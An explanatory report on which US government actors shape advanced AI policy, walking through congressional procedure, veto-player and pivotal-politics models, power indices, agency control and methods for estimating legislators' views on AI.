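# Which Government Actors Shape the Governance of Advanced AI, and How to Analyse Them

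## What government actors can do about advanced AI

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies make these models. Governments can regulate those companies, buy from them, control where the chips they depend on may go, or leave them alone. Government actors are the particular legislators, executive officials and agencies that make these decisions. Their powers differ greatly, and outsiders easily misjudge the differences because the people who talk most about AI are often not the ones who must agree to a new rule.

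Many of the most important government actors in AI are American. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes this to the reach of US law, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as key parts of the chip supply chain. This makes the federal government the most likely candidate for the world's most consequential AI regulator.

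### The decisions at stake

Government actors repeatedly face seven kinds of decision about advanced AI. One is whether a company must test a new model for dangerous abilities, and show the results to someone outside the company, before releasing it to the public. Federal rules still don't require this. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, and that the plan centres on independent audits and internal controls.

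Binding law on incident reporting exists, but only at the state level. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to report major incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. 80,000 Hours' companion guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, describes it as the first major state-level AI safety law in the country. Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes serious harm. Legislatures can write new liability rules for AI, and judges can extend old doctrines to new cases without a new statute.

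The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency inside the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips US companies may sell abroad and to whom. The federal government is also a large customer, so it can set terms when it buys AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, has had a big part in deciding how agencies buy and use AI. International agreements are mainly the responsibility of the president, who negotiates for the country.

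The remaining decision is which level of government sets the rules. Congress can displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption, even if the federal law puts few rules in its place. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a federal framework that would displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

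### How a federal rule comes about

Suppose a senator wants a law requiring companies to test their models before release. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, breaks the legislative process into steps, and the bill can fail at any of them.

A bill on AI testing goes first to a committee, a panel of members responsible for a subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up. The chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the few that get a hearing or a markup (the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber). If the chair has no interest in AI testing, the bill usually goes no further.

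The next stage is the floor, meaning the full chamber, and the two chambers work very differently. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills come up. They can use a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Or they can have the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, write special terms that let a bill pass with a simple majority. A united House majority can therefore pass almost any bill it wants.

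A Senate majority cannot. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can put off the final vote indefinitely (this is the filibuster). Ending debate takes a separate vote, called cloture, and three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of the 100 senators, must support it. The final vote then needs only a simple majority, which means that a bill can have 59 supporters and still die. The Senate avoids the procedure for much of its business by unanimous consent, but that gives every single senator something to withhold. And 60 is hard to reach. Democrats took nine Republican-held seats in the elections of November 2026 and will control the new Senate, yet they remain four votes short, as Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, pointed out. (Treaties face a higher bar still, two-thirds of the senators voting.)

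Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, it ordinarily becomes law. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president before it passes a bill, and the veto can change a bill even if he never uses it. Trump keeps that power until January 2029. Political scientists call an actor a veto player if a change requires that actor's agreement, and pivotal if that actor's change of mind would reverse the result.

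The testing bill therefore has poor odds on its own, and a sensible sponsor would look for another bill to attach it to. Some bills pass every year because hardly anyone is willing to see them fail. The best known of these must-pass bills is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts 64 fiscal years in a row with such an act, and the one for fiscal year 2025 included 794 pages of policy provisions and spending authorisations. Committees unconnected with defence often attach their own legislation to it.

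An opponent of the testing rule would now have to remove it in the negotiations or vote against the whole defence bill. That shifts power towards whoever negotiates the final text, typically members of the two armed services committees, who may see AI testing as a minor matter. 80,000 Hours warns that negotiators often dilute, delay or drop measures attached to a larger bill in this way.

Congress can also use budget bills to get around the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Under a procedure called reconciliation, 51 senators can pass a bill on spending and taxes, although strict rules limit what it can contain. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

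Congress often leaves details to an agency by giving it authority to write rules that bind people just as a statute does. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the process. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), responds to them and publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. Significant rules also go through the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, where staff check their costs and benefits and whether they fit the president's preferences. Courts can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute, and Congress can overturn a rule or forbid the agency to spend money enforcing it.

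Some rules, including those on military affairs, foreign affairs and government contracts, skip the comment stage. Officials who deal with chip exports or procurement may therefore be able to move much faster than officials who want to regulate, for example, the testing of commercial models.

The quickest instrument is the executive order, a written directive from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an order can have the force of law, but only if the president issues it under a power he already has. He can immediately order agencies to change how they buy AI, but he would first have to find legal authority to make a private company hand over its model for testing. Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order that Bill Clinton issued in February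 1993. George W. Bush revoked it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009. A statute, which usually needs the support of 60 senators, would have been far harder to reverse.

### Formal and informal power

Formal power is legal authority to decide, whether by voting, signing, vetoing, licensing, funding or suing. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse to let a company ship chips to a foreign buyer, and the company has to comply.

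Informal power is influence without legal authority. An official may draft the text that others vote on, control who gets a meeting, or be the person a senator trusts on the subject. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which brought agencies together to work on frameworks for managing AI risk. OSTP did not control the funding, but its staff helped shape where resources went by setting the agenda and coordinating the departments.

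Anyone can look up an office's formal authority, but its informal power is much harder to see without having worked in or near it. A list of influential officials based on public records will therefore tend to favour people with titles and votes over those whose influence comes from access to decision-makers.

### What it means to shape the outcome most

Saying that one actor shaped an outcome more than another requires a comparison with something that did not happen. An official's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with someone else in the post. For a bill it can be written as a difference in probabilities:

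influence of A = P(bill passes, with A in the post) − P(bill passes, with A's likely replacement in the post)

If a testing bill has a 60% chance of passing under one committee chair and would have had a 50% chance under the colleague who would otherwise have held the chair, her influence is ten percentage points. If she kills the bill and any colleague from her party would have killed it too, her influence is zero, even though newspapers will name her as the one who did it. The comparison is with the person who would likely have got the job instead, often someone of the same party who answers to the same leaders, so many apparently powerful people look less important.

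The closest idea in the AI governance literature is the "key actor" of *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. Key actors are those whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, either directly or by strongly affecting the decisions of others. Including indirect effects is useful because it allows advisers and drafters to count. But the definition measures the size of an actor's impact without considering what a replacement would have done, so the chair who killed the bill that would have failed anyway would still count.

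Influence in this sense is easily confused with visibility. People in Congress distinguish "show horses", who seek publicity, from "workhorses", who quietly draft bills and get them passed. Even a recorded vote can mislead about who had influence. No single senator's vote changed the outcome of the 99–1 vote on state AI laws, so identifying who shaped it requires looking at what happened before the vote.

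Rank is a poor guide too. In January 2022 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, forced a vote on weakening the filibuster for voting rights bills. He and 47 others voted for it, and it failed because two Democrats without his rank, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with the Republicans. (Strictly speaking, neither of them was decisive alone. With one more vote the change would have had 49, and it needed 50 plus the vice president's tie-breaker, so the influence belonged to the pair.)

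Expertise changes a rule only when someone with authority acts on it, so a specialist whom nobody consults has no influence, however well informed. But members of Congress rely heavily on their staff, and 80,000 Hours cites the journalist Robert Kaiser's observation that committee staffers can have more influence on the substance of legislation than the members they work for.

The formula keeps the post fixed and changes the person, so it doesn't measure how much the post itself matters. The person and the post need separate estimates. In his first term, Trump mainly blacklisted individual Chinese firms such as Huawei. Joe Biden then restricted whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled those broad controls back. The presidency gave both men great power over chip exports, but no one could have predicted from that alone how they would use it. Power can also change while people's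 views stay the same. When Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, every committee chair will pass to a Democrat, and senators who could previously only object will be able to choose which AI bills get a hearing.

### A first answer from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has published a numbered list of five kinds of US institution that it considers important for AI policy. It calls its picks "best guesses" and does not explicitly say that they are ranked by importance, although its reasons broadly support that reading.

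The Executive Office of the President ranks first because the president sets priorities that everyone else responds to, proposes the budget, leads foreign policy and can act within hours in a crisis. Presidents have also been stretching their powers for decades. The office has about 2,000 staff, who help to oversee an executive branch of roughly three million people. However, most White House offices have small budgets, depend on persuasion and see little of how policy works in practice.

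Federal departments and agencies determine much of a policy's effect through how they interpret and enforce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies for deceptive claims about AI. Departments and agencies also control exports and spend a lot of money, including about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024. But they are slow, and they answer to both Congress and the president.

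Congress ranks third, even though only Congress can pass binding national laws and decide the budget. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, and more and more policy comes from the executive branch. The guide's rule of thumb is that Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than individual members' offices, and the majority more than the minority, with the large exception that one influential member can outweigh an entire committee.

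Fourth, state governments often move faster than Congress, many have one party in control, and big companies sometimes follow a large state's rules nationwide. Their weakness is that federal law can preempt state law. Last, think tanks and advocacy organisations have no formal authority, and their influence is sometimes very high but hard to predict.

These reasons are plausible, but 80,000 Hours wrote the guide for people choosing a job, and that affects its ranking. It selects White House offices partly for the skills and contacts a newcomer would gain there, and it rates states partly on how much one capable employee can add to a thin staff. It lists committees instead of individual members mainly because members come and go, which makes sense for career planning but doesn't help identify which senator is currently blocking a bill. The ranking is a hypothesis about who changes outcomes.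 If it is right, the White House should have decided most of the important cases since 2023, Congress should mostly have blocked measures or passed them inside larger bills, and the states should have mattered only where the federal government let them.

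## Models of how government decisions are made

Testing 80,000 Hours' ranking requires working out what would have happened if other people had held those posts. Political scientists have several models for this, each of which simplifies a good deal to produce an answer.

### Counting votes

The simplest model uses only the voting rules. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, measured a voter's power by how often that voter is pivotal. Suppose voters join the supporters of a bill one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one who gives the bill enough votes to pass. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

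A small party can have as much voting power as a much larger one. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, where a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can pass one alone, so whichever party joins a coalition second is pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, including the party with 2% of the seats.

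For the US rules on passing bills and overriding vetoes, Sänkiaho (1970), in *Voting Strength in the Finnish Parliament 1951—1966*, reports that the power indices of a single representative, a single senator and the president are in the ratio 2:9:350, so the president has about 39 times the power of a senator and 175 times that of a representative. But the House, the Senate and the president, taken as three bodies, are in the ratio 5:5:2, which gives the president about a sixth of the total power.

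That share depends on which index is used. The Banzhaf index, a common alternative, ignores the order in which voters join and counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given voter left. The Mathematics Democracy Institute calculates that the president has 16% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 4% on the Banzhaf index.

The ranking depends much less on the choice of index. Powers (2017), in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, compared players by counting, for each possible size of coalition, how many winning coalitions would lose without them. A player with a higher count at every size ranks higher on any index, whatever weight it gives to each size. Powers proved that the president always ranks above a senator, and a senator above a representative. This matches 80,000 Hours' ranking of Senate offices above House offices, though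 Powers's result holds mainly because the Senate is the smaller chamber.

These calculations assume a simple majority is enough in the Senate. Shapley and Shubik noted that when a body becomes easier to block, its share of total power generally rises, so the 60-vote requirement should give the Senate a larger share than it has in the 5:5:2 split.

The index does not account for actors' preferences. It gave all 100 senators the same power in January 2022, when the filibuster's survival depended on Manchin and Sinema. A president who wants strict AI rules has the same index value as one who wants none. *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization* (Shapley, 1977) sets out a version that allows for ideological differences, which can change the results substantially. For example, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court have one vote each, so the ordinary index gives each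 of them about an 11% chance of being pivotal. *The Distribution of Power in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Frank and Shapley, 1981) added the justices' views, using data from the 1977–78 term, and put the figure for Justice Powell, who stood near the centre, at about 35%.

### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) focuses on preferences and compares political systems by their veto players, which can be individuals or collective bodies. The US constitution creates three: the president, the House and the Senate. In much of Western Europe the veto players are the parties in a governing coalition.

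An analyst needs to know what each veto player wants, what the status quo is and who makes the proposal. The policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo form what Tsebelis calls the winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo remains. Otherwise the agenda setter makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, choosing its preferred policy from the winset. The smaller the winset, the less it matters who the agenda setter is.

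The winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. Tsebelis tested this in *Veto Players* (2002), using laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or a few veto players passed significant laws more often, while those with many passed more laws overall, most of them minor. This is a reason not to measure a government's activity on AI by counting its AI laws.

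Counting veto players can mislead too. If one veto player's views lie between those of the others, that player will accept anything the others accept, so removing that player's veto would not change which policies can pass. Tsebelis calls this absorption.

The theory is better at predicting whether policy can change than which way it will go. Many veto players with widely differing views are enough to keep policy stable, but having few of them doesn't guarantee change, since a single ruler may be content with current policy. The theory is also hard to apply in the US, where a committee of members from both chambers often settles a bill's final text. Tsebelis concedes that outsiders can't identify the committee's exact preferences.

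### Pivotal politics: a worked example

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the rules of Congress. Krehbiel places legislators on a single scale and identifies those whose votes decide whether a bill survives a filibuster or a veto. The basic model does not include parties.

In this example, federal AI policy lies on a scale from 0 (no federal AI rules) to 100 (companies need a licence for advanced AI), and the status quo is 30. Each actor has an ideal point, which is the policy they would choose if the decision were theirs alone. Estimating ideal points is a separate problem. When senators are ranked from most to least willing to regulate, the median senator is at 55, the 60th is at 45 and the 67th is at 35. The president is at 10. The assumptions are that the median senator makes the proposal, that the House is no tighter a constraint than the Senate,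 and that each actor backs whichever option is closer to their ideal point.

An actor with an ideal point above the status quo will then accept a bill as far above that point as the status quo is below it:

strictest acceptable bill = 2 × ideal point − status quo

The median senator would like to pass a bill at 55. The 60th senator would accept anything up to 60, so a filibuster would fail. But the president prefers 30 to anything stricter and vetoes the bill. Overriding him takes 67 votes, and the 67th senator accepts nothing above 2 × 35 − 30 = 40. The median senator prefers 40 to 30, and so proposes about 40. (Strictly it must be a shade less, because at exactly 40 the 67th senator is indifferent.)

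Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | The 67th senator accepts no more |
| Median senator moves from 55 to 75 | 40 | The 67th senator's limit is the same |
| 67th senator moves from 35 to 40 | 50 | The limit rises to 2 × 40 − 30 |
| President moves from 10 to 45 | 55 | The president signs the median's preferred bill |
| Status quo is 36 instead of 30 | 36 | The 67th senator wants nothing stricter |
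| Status quo is 0 instead of 30 | 55 | The 67th senator would accept up to 70 |

In this example, making the median senator much more supportive of regulation would not change the result, but moving the 67th senator up five points would raise it by ten. Moving the president could change the result most, but only if he moved a long way. If he moved from 10 to 30, he would still veto every stricter bill.

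Abolishing the filibuster would make no difference to this bill because the 60th senator is "absorbed" in Tsebelis's sense, meaning that other veto players already block any change this senator would block. The Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 would be eleven votes short of overriding a veto on their own.

How much an actor matters also depends on where the other actors stand. With the president at 45, moving the median senator from 55 to 75 would raise the result from 55 to 60, the most that the president and the 60th senator would accept. Under the original president, the same move did not change the result.

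For anyone planning AI legislation, the most useful part of the example may be how the outcome depends on the status quo. Any policy between 35 and 55 is stuck, because the median senator won't loosen it and the 67th senator won't help tighten it over a veto. Krehbiel calls the full range of stuck policies the gridlock interval. Starting from no rules, the same senators would go straight to 55. But if Congress first passes the bill at 40, it can't go further until someone's position changes, so a modest law can block a stricter one later.

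Krehbiel used this reasoning to explain why gridlock is common even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers, and why the laws that do pass usually have far more than a bare majority behind them.

### What the example leaves out

The example gives the median senator control of the proposal and ignores the committee chairs and party leaders who control the calendar. Suppose the chair of the relevant committee has an ideal point of 32 and expects the full Senate to amend any AI bill to 40. The status quo of 30 is closer to what she wants, so she schedules no markup, and policy stays at 30 even though 67 senators would have voted for something close to 40. A chair with an ideal point of 45 would have let the bill through, so her counterfactual influence is ten points, though it would not appear in a record of votes.

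Bills with very different provisions can also sit at the same point on the scale. One bill at 40 might require every large developer to test its models, while another might cover three companies and let an agency add more later. If the 67th senator considers them equally strict, whoever drafts the bill chooses between them, and that choice could matter more than the difference between 40 and 50.

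AI bills often have more than one dimension, such as how strict the federal rules are and how much state law they preempt. Majorities may then prefer bill A to bill B, B to C, and C to A, so the order of the votes can decide which bill wins. Tsebelis credits Richard McKelvey with showing in 1976 that an agenda setter can have almost dictatorial power under these conditions.

Bargains across issues are the biggest problem. A bill at 50 is 15 points from the 67th senator's ideal point, while the status quo is only five points away, so she loses ten points by accepting the bill. If she cares little about AI compared with other issues (low salience), a promise of help on farm subsidies could easily be worth more to her than those ten points, and the limit of 40 would no longer hold.

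Such deals are fragile because a senator who votes first must trust colleagues to return the favour. Weingast and Marshall, who applied the economic theory of the firm to Congress, argue that legislative institutions exist partly to enforce these bargains. Committees limit which coalitions can form on an issue, so a member with secure influence over farm policy, for example, has less need to rely on a colleague's word.

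Tsebelis deliberately leaves such trades out, arguing that allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable to someone and systematic analysis impossible. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it makes the model less useful for AI, where sponsors often attach their measures to the annual defence bill. A president at 10 might well sign an AI provision at 50 if the alternative were to veto the entire defence bill. The worked example is therefore a better guide to stand-alone bills than to the bills most likely to become law.

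### How politicians control agencies

After a law passes, an agency has to carry it out. Principal-agent theory treats this as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as Congress, gives a task to an agent, such as the Commerce Department, which knows more about the work and may want something different. To apply the theory, an analyst needs to know how far their aims differ, how hard it is for the principal to check on the agent, and what the principal can do if the agent disobeys. The theory predicts that agencies will drift furthest from their instructions where checking is hardest.

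Legislators can check on agencies without watching them constantly. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) summarises the classic work on how they do this. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the late 1980s that politicians can design an agency's procedures in advance to make departures from their wishes more difficult and easier to notice. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had earlier distinguished "police patrols", in which politicians monitor an agency directly, from "fire alarms", in which they rely on outsiders to complain.

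The public comment period on a proposed rule works as a fire alarm, which depends on someone outside the agency having both the knowledge and the motive to object. AI companies usually have both, while the people whom a badly tested model might harm often have neither until the harm occurs. The comment period will therefore probably produce more alarms about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too weak.

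Congress may also be unable to respond to an alarm. Suppose the bill at 40 has become law, and the president has the agency enforce it so weakly that policy in practice is 35. The median senator wants to correct this, but the president would veto a correction and the 67th senator, who now has exactly what she wants, won't help override him. The president has taken back half of what Congress won. If he went down to 30, the 67th senator would again support a bill near 40, perhaps with wording that left him less room. (The calculation ignores the courts, which might force the agency to do more.)

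This fits Tsebelis's broader prediction that bureaucrats and judges become more independent of the legislature where many veto players make it hard to pass a new law. The evidence is better for judges than for bureaucrats.

Principal-agent theory works best with one principal whose aims are stable. American agencies answer to both Congress and the president, and elections regularly change who holds those offices. Peterson examines how this turnover affects the classic advice about procedures. The work covers governments' use of AI in their own administration, for example to review cases, rather than their regulation of the companies that make it.

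In the model, a government first adopts AI-assisted review. To make the results defensible, officials turn the system's uncertain outputs into fixed criteria that either pass an action or flag it for scrutiny. A later government inherits those criteria. If its leaders want to misuse an agency, against their political opponents for instance, they no longer have to persuade many separate officials to bend the rules. They can submit a decision, see whether the system flags it, and revise it until it passes. The chance that this covert route succeeds is

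p = 1 − exp(−(μ + ηxs))

where x is how much of the administration runs through the system, s is how standardised its criteria are, μ is the vulnerability that would exist anyway, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Openly illegal abuse may also succeed, with probability F₀. The chance that at least one of the two routes works is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−(μ + ηxs))

Standardisation lowers F₀, because violations become easier to spot, but it raises p, because what insiders learn from one case works in the next. The overall risk can therefore rise, as an example with invented numbers shows. With μ = 0.05, η = 1 and x = 0.5, raising s from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the chance of covert success from 22% to 36%. Even if the same reform cuts F₀ from 30% to 20%, the overall risk rises from about 45% to 49%.

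Peterson finds that early standardisation can protect against abuse while later standardisation can do harm, because the first rounds remove the most blatant abuses and further rounds deter less. In the model, better records for overseers always reduce the risk. The danger comes from making the criteria more predictable to insiders, and safeguards such as separating the officials who test decisions from those who carry them out reduce it. Governments may also find it hard to undo a system adopted under temporary pressure to save money. Peterson doesn't estimate the model's quantities for any real government, so the argument shows that standardisation can go from protective to harmful, but not how often this happens.

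### Decisions inside the executive

So far this report has modelled the president as a single point on a line. But many decisions about advanced AI, including those on chip exports, are made by an executive branch whose members disagree. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which grew out of his 1969 article, is the standard work on this problem. It explains the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 three times, with a different model each time.

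The rational actor model treats a government as if it were one person. An analyst identifies the national interest, the available choices and their likely consequences, then predicts that the government will choose whatever best serves its goals. On this account, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba because it showed resolve and left the Soviet Union a way to back down, whereas an air strike risked war. The model needs little information, but an analyst can nearly always find some goal that makes a past decision look sensible.

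Allison's organisational process model explains government decisions by the routines of large organisations. An analyst asks which agencies are involved and what they already know how to do, and predicts that they will soon do something similar. Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites much like those at home and at first barely camouflaged them, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. Kennedy's options also depended on existing military plans, and the air force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile. The model explains odd details and slow change well, but struggles with sudden departures from routine.

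In the governmental politics model, a decision is the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and access to the president. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for an air strike, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, came to favour a blockade. An analyst using this model would predict an official's position partly from his post, and the outcome from who attended the meetings and whom the president trusted.

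This is the most promising of Allison's models for finding informal power, and the hardest to use. It requires details of private discussions, which often come from participants with reasons to flatter themselves. Allison wrote the 1971 book before recordings of Kennedy's meetings became public, and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. The model can also exaggerate advisers' importance. A president picks his advisers and can dismiss them, so an adviser who appears to have won an argument may have had the job because he already agreed with the president.

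### Policy windows

None of these models explains why an issue comes up for decision in one year and not another. John Kingdon took up that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s.

Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In one, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a new statistic. In another, specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years before anyone important is interested. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of adoption, and it usually closes soon. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to attach a solution they already have to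 a problem before the window closes.

To apply the theory to AI, an analyst would look at which incidents worry officials, which draft laws exist and who has just taken office. If the theory is right, a serious AI accident would favour whichever proposals were ready beforehand, including ones written for a different problem. Kingdon also found that presidents, senior appointees and prominent members of Congress had the most influence over which subjects got attention, while staff, civil servants and outside experts had more influence over the alternatives considered. An analyst who looked only at who put AI on the agenda would therefore miss many of the people who shaped the options.

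The theory gives no probabilities and is little help in predicting whether a bill will survive a filibuster or a veto. Analysts also tend to identify windows after laws have passed through them, and they study failed attempts less. The claim can be tested only if someone writes down in advance which event would open a window, which proposal would benefit and who would push it.

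## Estimating what individual officials want and will do

The worked example assumed where each senator stood on AI regulation. In practice, an analyst has to estimate those positions from what officials do and say, and they have left little record on AI.

### Recorded votes

Political scientists usually start with roll calls, the votes for which a legislature records each member's choice. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out a standard version of the method. Each vote is a choice between two policies, the one that a Yea would bring in and the one that a Nay would keep. A legislator likes a policy less the further it lies from her ideal point, and a random term covers whatever else affects her:

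value of policy p to legislator i = −(xᵢ − p)² + random error

She votes Yea if the new policy is worth more to her than the old one. With normally distributed errors, the chance of that is

P(Yea) = Φ([2(b − q)xᵢ − (b² − q²)] / σ)

where xᵢ is her ideal point, b is the bill, q is the policy a Nay would keep and σ is the amount of randomness. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Suppose the bill is at 40, the status quo is at 30 and σ is 200 (an invented figure). A senator at 35, halfway between the two policies, has a 50% chance of voting Yea. At 45 the chance is 84%, and at 25 it is 16%.

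In practice analysts see only the Yeas and Nays, so they have to estimate the ideal points and the bills' positions together, by finding the values that best account for the votes. For the Senate of 1997–98, with 100 senators and 534 non-unanimous votes, there are 1,168 unknowns. The scale also has no natural zero or direction, so analysts have to set them, for example by putting the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1.

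The method describes general ideology well. For the House of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues' model correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes using one left–right scale. (These were votes the model had already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting new ones.)

Estimating ideal points from recorded votes works much less well on AI. A single vote mostly reveals which side of the halfway point between the two outcomes a member is on, so a precise estimate needs many votes with halfway points in different places. Congress has held few recorded votes on AI, and some of the best known were nearly unanimous, including the 99–1 vote on state AI laws. The vote on the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, was 409–2, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Such votes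 give some information about the one or two dissenters and almost none about how the other members compare. W-NOMINATE, a widely used program for estimating ideal points, discards lopsided votes.

General ideology scores will misplace anyone whose view of AI doesn't match the rest of their politics. Josh Hawley, for example, is a conservative Republican senator and one of the most forceful critics of AI in Congress. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) addresses this problem by letting a legislator's position shift from one issue to another. But estimating the shift requires votes on the issue, so the method is least useful for issues on which Congress has rarely voted.

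Votes on large packages are even harder to interpret. A senator's vote for a defence bill with an AI provision in it mainly shows her view of the defence bill. Clinton and colleagues also warn that ideal points estimated by assuming sincere voting should not be used to test theories in which members trade votes.

### Bills, hearings, interviews and money

Members of Congress choose which bills to sponsor, so sponsorship can indicate what they want even when leaders never schedule a vote. In July 2026, for instance, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the sponsor and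 the number of cosponsors of each federal AI bill.

Sponsoring a bill takes little effort or political risk, though, especially when the bill has no chance of passing. It is good evidence that a member, or someone on her staff, cares about the subject, but it doesn't show whether she would call in a favour to advance it.

Hearings produce far more text than votes or bills. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages, most about three lines long, into themes. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed the same three beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development can't be stopped, and American companies are advancing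 American values by building it.

Leach argues that the senators adopted these beliefs from the industry and often dropped the qualifications. One pair of quotations supports this well. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Other pairs are less convincing. Leach matches Senator Cory Booker's remark that there was no way to put the AI genie in the bottle with an Nvidia executive's use of the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Booker may have got the idea from the industry in some other way, or from the general conversation in 2023.

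Remarks in transcripts can also be ambiguous. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach reads this as a belief that the technology is inevitable, but it could as easily be an experienced senator's guess about what his colleagues would do. The remark also doesn't show how he would vote if a pause reached the floor.

Interviews can reveal things that no transcript contains, such as who drafted a text or what compromise an official would have accepted. Dean Ball's account of the White House's AI Action Plan is evidence of this kind. Like the accounts Allison relied on, it may flatter the person giving it.

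Donation figures are exact, but they are better evidence about the donor than about the recipient. By the end of June 2026, the two biggest AI political action committees had put at least $44 million into 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). A committee may back a candidate because he already agrees with it or because it hopes he will. It may also want to influence candidates who receive none of the money. One interviewee in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) expects the winning side to use its victories to threaten other candidates. If that is right, spending on 40 candidates could change the behaviour of hundreds of members, and donation records would not show that effect.

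Some groups ask candidates directly. Public First Action, an advocacy group tied to three political action committees, planned to send candidates a questionnaire on subjects including whistleblower protections and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The answers will be unusually specific, but candidates will give them knowing that the group's allied committees have money to spend.

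### "What Washington Says About AGI"

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to have AI read everything that the 535 members of Congress have said about AI, a task that would take one person a very long time. The attempt cost about $300. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, used web search to research each member's public statements. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove the member's views. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant it was one consideration among others, and 100 meant it was the only consideration. The author plotted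 these scores against ideology scores from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

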